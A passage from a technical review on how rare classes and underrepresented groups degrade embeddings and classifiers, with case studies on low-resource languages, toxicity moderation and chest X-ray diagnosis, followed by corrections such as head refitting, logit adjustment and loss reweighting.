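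To test whether reducing the crowding helped, Meyer and Buys continued training each model on ten African languages, with and without an extra penalty on the final layer. One penalized high average cosine similarity between tokens, as Gao and colleagues had proposed, and the other penalized low IsoScore. Both penalties changed the geometry as intended, and the cosine penalty lowered average similarity by between 0.18 and 0.69.

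Accuracy on tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Compared with ordinary continued training, the cosine penalty changed a model's average score by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had the largest drop in similarity, gained 0.1 points. The best result was in mathematics, where one of the largest Gemma model's scores rose from 15.6% to 16.5%. The IsoScore penalty did slightly worse overall.

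Meyer and Buys describe crowding as a factor in poor performance, but their results suggest that it is a small one, or mostly a symptom of a model having learned little about a language. However, several models scored so close to chance that a real benefit would have been hard to detect. Zhang, Gao and colleagues had also proved, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, that the cosine penalty cannot always prevent the degeneration.

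More informative training examples improved sentence embeddings for Hausa in *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages* (Basoz, Horne and Opper, 2026). The paper compared the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings with human ratings. For XLM-R, a multilingual model, the correlation was 0.61 in Korean and 0.04 in Hausa. Contrastive training on unlabelled Hausa sentences raised the Hausa correlation to 0.45. Training with a similar and a contradictory English sentence for each Hausa one, both written by a large language model, raised it to 0.58.

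### Names of countries and people

Rare names matter because they often belong to poorer places and minority groups. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) found that countries with rarer names in the training text had less distinct embeddings, and that models were less likely to predict them correctly. A country's GDP correlated closely with how often its name appeared. Tokenisers split rarer names into pieces more often, but splitting can't be the whole explanation, because models also missed rarely mentioned countries whose names were single tokens.

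*Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) examines American first names in four models, including BERT and GPT-2. Names used mainly by women or by people who are not white appeared less often in the models' training text. The embeddings of rarer names also varied less from one sentence to another, with rank correlations between frequency and this self-similarity as strong as −0.76. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret this as overfitting to the few contexts in which the name appeared during training.

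In BERT, rarer minority names were also more closely associated with unpleasant words. This association may come from prejudice in the texts that mention these names rather than from the names' rarity, much as gendered wording may explain some of the distances in the biography experiment. An auditor can compare names from different groups that are equally frequent and that the tokeniser splits into the same number of pieces. Any difference that remains must have a cause other than frequency or tokenisation.

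### Toxicity and moderation classifiers

Platforms use text classifiers to flag abusive posts. A classifier can fail a group by flagging its harmless posts or by missing abuse, and the two errors point to different problems in the scores. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that harmless posts average 0 and toxic ones 3, and that the classifier flags anything above 1.5:

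| Posts | Harmless posts flagged | Toxic posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Common dialect | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Dialect in which every post scores 1 point higher | 31% | 0.6% |
| Language in which toxic posts average only 1 | 6.7% | 69% |

A separate threshold would correct the errors in the second row. In the third row, any threshold that catches more abuse also flags many more harmless posts, so the classifier needs a better embedding or a different head.

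The best-known case resembles the second row. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used set of tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier labelled 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The main cause was that annotators had rated tweets in the dialect as toxic more often, rather than a shortage of examples, so the classifier learned to treat the dialect as a marker of toxicity. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in.

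In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and posts arguing against hate, and missed too much hate expressed in coded language.

The main finding for less common languages is that hate speech detectors perform poorly and that standard tests overstate their performance. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2025) labelled a random sample of one day's tweets in eight languages. Detectors performed far worse on these tweets than on academic datasets, especially for non-European languages.

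A hate speech classifier's flags can be correct far less often in use than on a test set, partly because hate is rare in ordinary posts. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and flags 5% of the others. On a test set that is half hateful, 94% of its flags are correct. If 1% of posts are hateful, 10,000 posts produce 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 14% are correct. An audit of a moderation system therefore needs a random sample of real posts in each language, as well as enough posts known to be abusive to measure how much abuse the system misses.

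### Rarity, biased labels or split words?

Biased labels can make an unfair classifier look fair. Suppose that 1,000 dialect posts are all harmless, but annotators unfamiliar with the dialect labeled 300 of them toxic. The classifier flags 280 of those 300 and 40 of the other 700. Under the original labels, it appears to wrongly flag 40 of 700 harmless posts, or 5.7%, when it actually wrongly flags 320 of 1,000, or 32%. Collecting more posts labeled the same way would reinforce the error, so the auditor should have speakers of the dialect relabel a random sample before measuring anything else.

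Splitting is harder to separate from rarity, because tokenisers keep common words whole and break up rare ones. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) compared BERT with models that use a much larger vocabulary and give each word its own entry. In one test, a model with a 500,000-word vocabulary correctly predicted hidden medium-frequency words 35.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for BERT. The whole-word models also did better on rarer words, but hardly better on frequent ones. Every model's accuracy still fell as words became rarer, so removing the splits solved only part of the problem.

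How an auditor measures split words can also create a difference. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) represents each split word by its first piece, which other words may share. Comparing whole words only with each other avoids this.

Salesky and colleagues gave their translation model images of text as input instead of tokens. Words that look alike then share what the network learns, even when the words are rare. In plots of the embeddings, rare word pieces clustered less tightly than in an ordinary model. Translation from Belarusian, which had only 4,509 training sentences, improved from 19.2 to 28.5 on BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

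Across languages, the improvement correlated with the amount of training text in the same script (0.70) but had no clear relationship with the amount in the language itself. Belarusian benefited from more than 600,000 sentences in Cyrillic, while results got worse for Bengali and Tamil, whose scripts had only about 5,000 sentences each. Sharing parts of words can make up for a shortage of data in one language if related text is plentiful, but a language with a rare script still needs more text of its own.

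## Auditing medical image classifiers

Public chest X-ray datasets often record each patient's sex and age, so researchers can change a group's share of the training data and measure the effect on diagnosis. Their experiments show that underrepresentation can make diagnosis less accurate for a group, and that some gaps between groups remain after the group is no longer underrepresented.

### Changing the share of women in the training data

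In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases. They varied the share of training images that came from women, using 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They kept the total number of images the same and included equal numbers of cases of each disease for both sexes. Their main experiments used 20 random splits of the NIH dataset, which contains 112,120 X-rays from a US research hospital. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

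Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Moderate imbalance also did harm, as average performance on a sex was significantly lower when it supplied 25% of the images than when it supplied half. Training on equal numbers did not harm either sex. Performance on women, for example, did not differ significantly between networks trained on half women and networks trained only on women. The pattern also held for two other network designs and for CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Hospital.

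Women and men therefore seem to share many of the features that indicate disease. But because the total number of images was fixed, cutting women's share from 50% to 25% also halved the number of images of women, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a group's share from the effect of its number of images.

*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* studied models that estimate how unusual a person's brain measurements are, and found that error also grew with imbalance. Mean squared error rose by an estimated 0.03 to 0.05 when one sex outnumbered the other four to one, and by 0.08 to 0.09 at ten to one.

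Unequal numbers of training images do not fully explain why X-ray classifiers perform differently for men and women. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on datasets with 0%, 50% and 100% women. They used one X-ray per patient, because some patients have dozens and would otherwise dominate training. For most combinations of disease and dataset, the networks did not consistently do better on the sex with more training images. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), networks did better on men in the NIH data even after training only on women, while in CheXpert the gap was reversed.

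This reversal makes anatomy an unlikely explanation. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of each image to remove the breasts did not close the gaps either. Weng and colleagues found large pneumothorax gaps only when they tested on NIH images, regardless of which dataset they had trained on. The cause therefore probably lies in the NIH images or their labels.

Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are one possible cause of performance gaps between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on those with a drain but no collapsed lung. The drain is a misleading cue, like the background in Waterbirds. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 50% of those without. If 70% of men's cases and 50% of women's cases have drains, the classifier finds 78% of the men's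 cases and 70% of the women's, even if the training data contain equal numbers of each.

### Missed disease and its possible causes

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how often a classifier labels a sick patient "no finding", which they call the underdiagnosis rate. They trained networks on each of three datasets, CheXpert, the NIH data and MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images from a Boston hospital), and on all three combined. They used the same threshold for all patients.

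In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among people under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

Rarity alone does not explain these results. Women had raised rates although they supplied 48% of the images, while Asian patients, who supplied 3%, did not. The smallest groups defined by combined attributes did not consistently have the highest rates either. In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, although the test set contained only 37 "no finding" images of people over 80.

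Groups whose disease was missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were selectively underdiagnosing these groups rather than making more errors of every kind. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that differences in disease frequency can produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, for example, 9% of Black women over 40 are labeled "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40.

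By Bayes' rule, that difference raises the log-odds of being healthy by about 1 for every younger patient. Suppose that the scores of sick and healthy patients are normally distributed with centres 2 standard deviations apart, and that the threshold misses 20% of sick older patients. If the network can tell a patient's age from the X-ray, even a perfectly calibrated one gives these results:

| | Older women | Younger women |
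|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy | 20% | 37% |
| Healthy patients called sick | 12% | 5% |
| "Healthy" results that are wrong | 70% | 59% |

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their own data, where a "healthy" result was more often right for women and younger people. They argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable, because a sick patient sent home is harmed whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, since a different threshold can correct for disease frequency, while wrong labels have to be replaced.

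The objection also concerns wrong labels. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and its F1 score for "no finding" in CheXpert was as low as 0.76 against radiologists' own annotations. If doctors overlooked disease in one group, the training and test labels contain the same mistakes. As with the mislabelled dialect posts, the test then counts a classifier's copied mistakes as correct and its detections of the overlooked disease as false alarms.

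Some performance measures can also make a difference in disease frequency look like an effect of underrepresentation in the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the lowest F1 scores for patients under 40 in three datasets and attributes them to that group's small share of the data. But F1 also falls when a disease is less common among the patients tested, even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. A classifier that detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people has an F1 of 0.73 if 20% of patients are sick, and 0.43 if 5% are.

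AUC does not depend on disease frequency in this way, and *CLARiTy* (2025) reports it by age for the NIH test set. AUC was again lowest for patients under 40, at 0.770, although they supplied a third of the images. It was 0.814 for patients aged 75 or over, who supplied only 2%, and 0.812 for those aged 60 to 74.

### Looking inside the embedding

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, combined a fairer test set with a direct inspection of the embedding. They first resampled the test images so that racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease frequency. Each network used one threshold, set for a false positive rate of 20% overall:

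| Measure and dataset | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick patients called healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling removed most of the underdiagnosis gap, which suggests that the gap came from the make-up of the test set. The gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients also had fewer false positives and a slightly higher AUC than white patients, so the threshold was the main problem. In CheXpert, Black patients had a lower AUC than white patients (0.85 compared with 0.87), so a separate threshold would not be enough.

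The second step used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. Glocker and colleagues projected 1,000 patients from each racial group onto the first four directions, noted which ones separated sick from healthy, and checked whether the same directions also separated the sexes or racial groups. For each pair of groups they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

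$$D = \max_t \left|F_A(t) - F_B(t)\right|$$

Here $F_A(t)$ is the share of group A whose projection is at most $t$. With 1,000 patients per group, a single test at the 5% level can flag two normal distributions only 0.15 standard deviations apart, but with 50 per group they must be about 0.7 standard deviations apart. An auditor should therefore report the size of the difference as well as its significance.

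Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, applied the method to a foundation model, a pretrained network whose embeddings are reused for many tasks. Its developers had used contrastive training to separate normal from abnormal images among more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. In the three directions most related to disease, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups showed significant differences, compared with 4 of 12 for an ordinary network trained on CheXpert.

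Classifiers built on the foundation model also had wider performance gaps. Performance, measured as the detection rate minus the false positive rate, was 6.8% to 7.8% lower than the average across groups for women on the "no finding" label, and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the model "may be unsafe for clinical applications".

The researchers could not establish the cause. More than 700,000 of the foundation model's training images came from India, which may have contributed to the racial gaps. But the model's embedding was also frozen, because its developers gave outsiders access only to its output. The ordinary network had adapted its whole embedding to CheXpert.

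### Encoding a group and using it

An embedding can reveal a patient's group without the classifier using that information. Suppose the first coordinate separates sick from healthy patients, and the second places men around −3 and women around 3, with a standard deviation of 1. A new head could identify sex with 99.9% accuracy, but the scores of a disease head with weights (1, 0) would not depend on the second coordinate. If $v$ is the difference between two groups' mean embeddings among patients with the same disease status, a linear head with weights $w$ gives those groups average scores that differ by $w \cdot v$, which is zero in this example.

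To test whether a classifier encodes patients' group membership, auditors usually freeze the network and train a new head to predict the group from its embedding. In their study of CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues predicted race from a disease classifier's embedding with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. But a network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and one with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Being able to predict race from the embedding therefore does not show that the network learned to recognise race from disease training, let alone that the disease head uses this information.

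Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use separately in six networks. To measure use, they subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, retrained the disease heads and recorded the drop in AUC, averaged over ten findings:

| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Drop in AUC for findings |
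|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The drop depended mostly on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding. Removing race also barely changed the gap in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Part of that gap may be noise from small groups, since the groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767 when averaged over all findings.

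The method removes only linear information. A small neural network could still identify sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91) from the altered embeddings, so a classifier more flexible than a linear head might still use this information.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, also found that the strength of demographic encoding was a poor predictor of performance gaps between groups. They trained several classifiers on the frozen network Rad-DINO. Features from its early layers encoded race most weakly but gave the largest performance gaps. Their most accurate design combined features from several layers and raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.79 to 0.86. This design narrowed the gaps for some diseases but widened them for others.

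*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined classifiers for X-ray, eye and skin images and concluded that encoding demographic attributes leads to fairness gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking each model for this by measuring whether its fairness changes with the strength of the encoding.

Biased labels are one case where encoding matters. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write a classifier's prediction as a mixture over groups $a$:

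$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

If the image $x$ reveals the patient's group, the network can learn a separate rule for each group, including any errors in that group's labels. Otherwise, it applies the same mixture of those rules to everyone. Suppose two groups are equally large and the labels miss 25% of disease cases in one of them. A patient from that group with a true risk of 60% gets a score of 45% if the network can recognise the group and 52.5% if it can't, so with a threshold of 50%, only the network that recognises the group classifies the patient as disease-free.

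Jones and Glocker mislabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. The false labels significantly reduced accuracy only where a network could predict the group with an AUC above 0.9. Networks exceeded that level for every chest X-ray attribute tested, but reached only 0.64 for sex in eye photographs.

### Whether larger or more varied data narrow the gap

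Combining datasets did not remove the underdiagnosis gaps. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a classifier on all 707,626 images from three hospitals, women were still underdiagnosed more often than men, and people under 20 more often than any other age group.

More images of a group don't always help. The MIMIC-CXR training set that Glocker and colleagues used had 19,934 images of Black patients, compared with 5,596 in CheXpert. On CheXpert test images, the network trained on CheXpert detected 71% of Black patients' effusions and 77% of white patients', while the network trained on MIMIC-CXR detected 69% and 74%, a gap almost as wide. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more images of Black patients.

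Medical image-text models, which learn from X-rays and their written reports, also show gaps between demographic groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found a difference of about 20 percentage points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR, although the two groups had similar numbers of images (29,209 and 25,350). Training on medical images does not guarantee a smaller gap. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of nine networks, one trained on ordinary photographs had the smallest racial gap, 0.056. CheXzero, an image-text model trained on chest X-rays, had a gap of 0.059, and a network trained on labelled NIH X-rays had a gap of 0.083.

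Synthetic images can also add variety, but showing that they help a rare group requires enough real images of that group. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), a study of synthetic X-rays, used a MIMIC-CXR validation set with 1,295 images, two of them of Asian men.

The recorded groups may also be the wrong ones to check. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a classifier's results for enlarged hearts differ by at most 0.02 between men and women on each measure. It then searches the embedding for poorly served groups that the patient records do not define.

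To test whether rarity causes a gap, an auditor can extend the halving check for linear heads to the whole network by retraining it several times, each time leaving out a random half of the group's images. If the group's accuracy hardly changes, the auditor should first check the labels, the disease frequencies and misleading features such as chest drains.

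## Choosing and checking a correction

An auditor can find out whether the boundary or the embedding needs correcting by freezing the embedding and training a new linear head, as in the test from the section on contrastive training. The auditor should train the new head on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every combination of class and group. If the gap between groups closes, the old boundary was the cause. If the gap remains, the embedding may be the cause, or the new head may have had too few training examples.

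### Refitting the head

A new head can recover much of the lost accuracy on rare classes, as Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, showed. In their networks, larger classes had longer weight vectors, which gave them larger regions of the embedding. After the researchers refitted the head on equal numbers from each class, the lengths were almost the same. The table shows accuracy on Places-LT, a set of 365 kinds of scene with between 5 and 4,980 training images each:

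| Head | Common classes (over 100 images) | Medium classes | Rare classes (under 20 images) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.7% | 27.3% | 8.2% | 30.2% |
| Refitted on balanced batches | 42.0% | 37.6% | 24.9% | 36.7% |
| Original, with lengths partly equalised | 37.8% | 40.7% | 31.8% | 37.9% |

The method in the last row needs no training. It divides each weight vector by $\|w_k\|^\tau$, where $\tau$ lies between 0 (no change) and 1 (equal lengths). With $\tau = 0.5$, a vector that was 2.4 times as long as another ends up 1.55 times as long. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) still uses this method, partly because it adds no training time.

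Kang and colleagues compared several ways of sampling the same imbalanced data and found that ordinary sampling gave the best embedding. They suggested that imbalance might not be a problem for learning a good embedding, but their experiments do not show this because they did not include an embedding trained on balanced data. Dullerud and colleagues made that comparison and found that a gap of at least 13 points between common and rare bird species remained after they trained a new classifier.

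*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a network often learns the right features for rare groups even if its last layer relies on the wrong ones. In the Waterbirds dataset, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network trained on this dataset was 73.8% accurate on its worst group. When the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained with balanced backgrounds. A network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% on grey ones.

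These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on artificial images, with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. A refitted head could usually classify the bottom half well, but it failed when the digit had predicted the label perfectly during training and the bottom half was a small photograph of a car or truck. An embedding can therefore lack a difficult feature if an easier one always predicts the label in the training data.

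Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the head did not help where group imbalance dominated. Their result may differ from that of Kirichenko and colleagues partly because, when group labels were missing, they balanced only the classes, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues balanced every combination of bird and background. Kirichenko and colleagues also got significantly better results from held-out examples than from reused training examples. Rare training examples often lie in tight clusters that don't show where new members of the group will fall.

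A small refitting set can make a good embedding look bad. Suppose the embedding has 512 dimensions and two classes have centres 4 standard deviations apart. The best head misclassifies 2.3% of each class. A head whose weight vector is the difference between the two class averages misclassifies about 9% when fitted to 50 examples of each class, and 3% when fitted to 500. To allow for this, the auditor can fit one head to the rare group and another to an equally large sample of the common group, then test each on new members of its own group. Any difference between the two error rates then can't be due to sample size.

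### Adjusting the logits

If the rare class's scores are simply too low, a new intercept is enough. Logit adjustment sets it from the class frequencies. If $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples in class $k$, the adjusted logit is

$$z_k' = z_k - \ln \pi_k$$

With two classes, only the difference between the adjustments matters, so this is the same as adding $\ln R$ to the rare class's logit, where $R$ is the imbalance ratio. In the earlier example with a 95-to-5 split and class centres at −1 and 1, the log-odds of the rare class are $2x - \ln 19$. Adding $\ln 19$ leaves $2x$, which moves the boundary back to the midpoint, $x = 0$.

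A smaller adjustment may still be the better choice. Among 1,000 cases, 50 of them rare, the expected errors are:

| Added to the rare logit | Rare cases missed | Common cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 of 50 | 6 of 950 |
| $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ | 18 of 50 | 45 of 950 |
| $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ | 8 of 50 | 151 of 950 |

If missing a rare case does $c$ times as much harm as a false alarm, the adjustment that minimises total harm is $\ln c$. Choosing $\ln 19$ therefore treats one missed case as being as harmful as 19 false alarms, which may be reasonable for a treatable cancer but not for a minor skin condition.

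The formula also assumes that the logits are on the right scale. If training has made them five times too large, adding $\ln 19$ moves the boundary by 0.29 instead of 1.47. Choosing the adjustment on held-out data is therefore safer. The adjusted scores overstate the rare class's probability, so anyone who reports a risk to a patient should use calibrated scores without the adjustment.

**Adjusting during training.** Balanced softmax adds $\ln \pi_k$ to each logit inside the training loss and leaves it out when the model makes predictions:

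$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y + \ln \pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + \ln \pi_k}}$$

The added term accounts for the class frequencies, so the network doesn't have to build them into its logits. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested whether refitting the head still helps after such training. They froze each network and retrained its head on batches with equal numbers from the sampled classes, reusing the training data. The table shows accuracy before and after the refit:

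| Dataset | Common classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, imbalance ratio 100 | 61.9% → 57.2% | 19.9% → 25.1% | 40.7% → 41.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 63.6% → 54.5% | 38.2% → 45.1% | 51.0% → 49.4% |
| Places-LT | 36.8% → 26.2% | 18.6% → 28.4% | 27.6% → 28.4% |

Accuracy on rare classes rose in every run, across eight combinations of dataset and imbalance ratio. Because the embedding was frozen, the gains must have come from the head. But part of each gain may reflect a stronger preference for rare classes. The refit trains the head on equal numbers of examples from each class, yet its loss still contains $\ln \pi_k$, as if class frequencies were unequal. A head with intercepts would correct for frequency twice. This head has no intercepts and keeps all its weight vectors the same length, which limits the effect. Even so, on Places-LT the refitted head did worse on common classes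 than on rare ones. Terven and colleagues did not test a refit without the $\ln \pi_k$ term.

Even after the refit, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 32 points lower for rare classes than for common ones. The remaining gap is probably due to the embedding or to the shortage of examples, since rare classes in this set have 20 images or fewer.

### Unequal margins and group thresholds

Another approach is to require a wider margin for rare classes during training. The LDAM loss, which Kang and colleagues describe, subtracts a margin proportional to $n_k^{-1/4}$ from the logit of an example's own class, so the network must give that class a higher logit to reach the same loss. A class with 50 images gets a margin 3.2 times as large as one with 5,000. Lyu and colleagues proved that unequal margins change only the intercept when the embedding is frozen and the classes are separable. LDAM can therefore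 do more than change the intercept only if it also changes the embedding or the classes overlap. In Terven and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, LDAM reached 14.4% accuracy on rare classes, compared with 9.9% for ordinary training and 19.9% for balanced softmax.

A class's margin should depend on how widely its examples scatter as well as how many there are. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MARGIN*, give an example from software security. Almost all "double free" bugs follow one pattern, in which a program releases the same memory twice, but memory-bounds errors take many forms. Memory-bounds errors would therefore scatter more widely even if both classes had the same number of examples. To account for this, the method sets each class's margin from its estimated concentration.

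**Group thresholds** can help when a boundary is tilted. In the earlier example with a 46-degree tilt, the head misclassified 1.7% of birds on their usual background and 77% of the others. A separate threshold for each background would make the error 24% for every combination of bird and background. Separate thresholds correct the displacement of the scores but not the direction of the weight vector, so the error would stay above the 16% that a head with no tilt would reach. They also require each case's group label at prediction time, and an incorrect label can increase the error.

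### Weighting the loss

Many developers multiply the loss on each rare example by a constant, such as the imbalance ratio. In 2019 Byrd and Lipton reported that the effect of such weights can fade as a deep network continues to train. A short calculation shows why. For an example at distance $r$ on the correct side of the boundary, the loss is roughly $e^{-r\|w\|}$. A weight of $c$ changes it to

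$$c\,e^{-r\|w\|} = e^{-\|w\|\left(r - \frac{\ln c}{\|w\|}\right)}$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln c / \|w\|$. With $c = 19$, this distance is 1.47 when $\|w\|$ is 2, 0.15 when it is 20, and 0.015 when it is 200. If the network separates its training data and nothing limits $\|w\|$, the boundary ends up nearly where it would be without example weights. Strong weight decay or a short training run preserves more of the effect.

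Large weights can also do harm. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, compared nine ways of weighting the loss on CIFAR-100, including equal weights. These are four of them, with accuracy on balanced test data:

| Imbalance ratio | Equal weights | Weights of $1/n_k$ | Weights of $1/\sqrt{n_k}$ | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
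| 50 | 45.5% | 47.7% | 47.9% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 41.6% | 38.2% | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| 200 | 36.8% | 25.3% | 35.7% | 43.1% |

At a ratio of 200, the smallest class has two or three images, and with weights of $1/n_k$ each of them counts as much as about 200 images from the largest class. The network probably changes its embedding to fit accidental details of those few images. The best-performing method avoids this by lowering a class's weight when its loss is high, which pushes the weighted losses toward equality. It separately raises the weights of classes that appear in few batches.

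Refitting the head or choosing an intercept afterwards avoids both problems. Neither distorts the embedding, and the auditor can measure the effect directly.

### Collecting more examples

When a refit leaves a gap because examples are scarce, more data from the rare group is the most direct remedy. In 2021 Rolf and colleagues modelled a group's error as a curve that depends on both the group's size $n_g$ and the size of the whole dataset $n$:

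$$\text{error}_g = a\,n_g^{-p} + b\,n^{-q} + c$$

The first term falls as the group grows, the second falls as the dataset grows, whoever supplies the new examples, and $c$ is the error that remains however much data there is. Suppose that $a = b = 1$, $p = q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.05$, and that the group supplies 100 of 10,000 examples:

| New examples | Group's error |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| 10,000 from other groups | 15.7% |
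| 100 from the group | 13.1% |

Here 100 examples from the group help about ten times as much as 10,000 from everyone else. In other problems the second term may dominate, for example if the groups share most of the relevant features. A developer can estimate the curve by retraining on subsets that vary $n_g$ and $n$ separately, which the experiment on women's share of chest X-rays didn't do. If the estimated $c$ is high, the developer should check the labels and image quality before collecting more data.

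**Why equal shares may not be best.** The same curve shows how to divide a fixed budget among groups. Suppose that only the first term differs between two groups, with $p = 0.5$. The average of the two groups' errors is lowest when

$$\frac{n_B}{n_A} = \left(\frac{a_B}{a_A}\right)^{2/3}$$

If $a_B$ is twice $a_A$, group B should supply 61% of the examples. Making the two error rates equal would require 80%. Equal shares are best for both goals only if the groups are equally hard to learn.

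If the aim is instead to minimise error over the whole population, and group B makes up 5% of that population and is as hard to classify as the other group, the best share of the training data for group B is 12%, because each additional example helps a small group more than a large one. A random sample would therefore contain too few members of group B even for a developer who cares only about average error. Similarly, in the experiment with 89 mixes of faces, a mix with 40% African faces had higher and more even accuracy than a balanced mix.

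### Discarding and inventing examples

Subsampling discards common examples until the classes or groups are equally large. It can lower worst-group error, which seems to contradict standard learning theory's prediction that more data reduces error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* explains that the usual theory bounds the error of the worst classifier that fits the training data, whereas training finds one specific classifier, whose position depends on the most extreme examples.

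In a large embedding, subsampling the common class makes the weight vector noisier because it discards information about where that class lies. In the earlier example with 512 dimensions, class centres 4 standard deviations apart, 50 rare examples and many common ones, the original head misclassifies 29% of the rare class. Subsampling the common class to 50 examples makes the error rate for each class about 9%, while keeping all the data and moving the intercept makes it 6%. Subsampling is more useful when the boundary is tilted, which moving the intercept can't correct.

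**Interpolation.** SMOTE creates each artificial rare example at a random point on the line between a real one and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. These points add little information. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, where neighbours are almost as far apart as random pairs, the artificial points have on average only about two-thirds the variance of real examples, so they make the class look more compact than it is. They also stay between existing training points, while a network that has overfitted the rare class places unseen members of that class elsewhere. When the common class is very large, interpolation also has little effect on the head, because by Owen's result the head depends only on the rare class's mean, which interpolation hardly changes.

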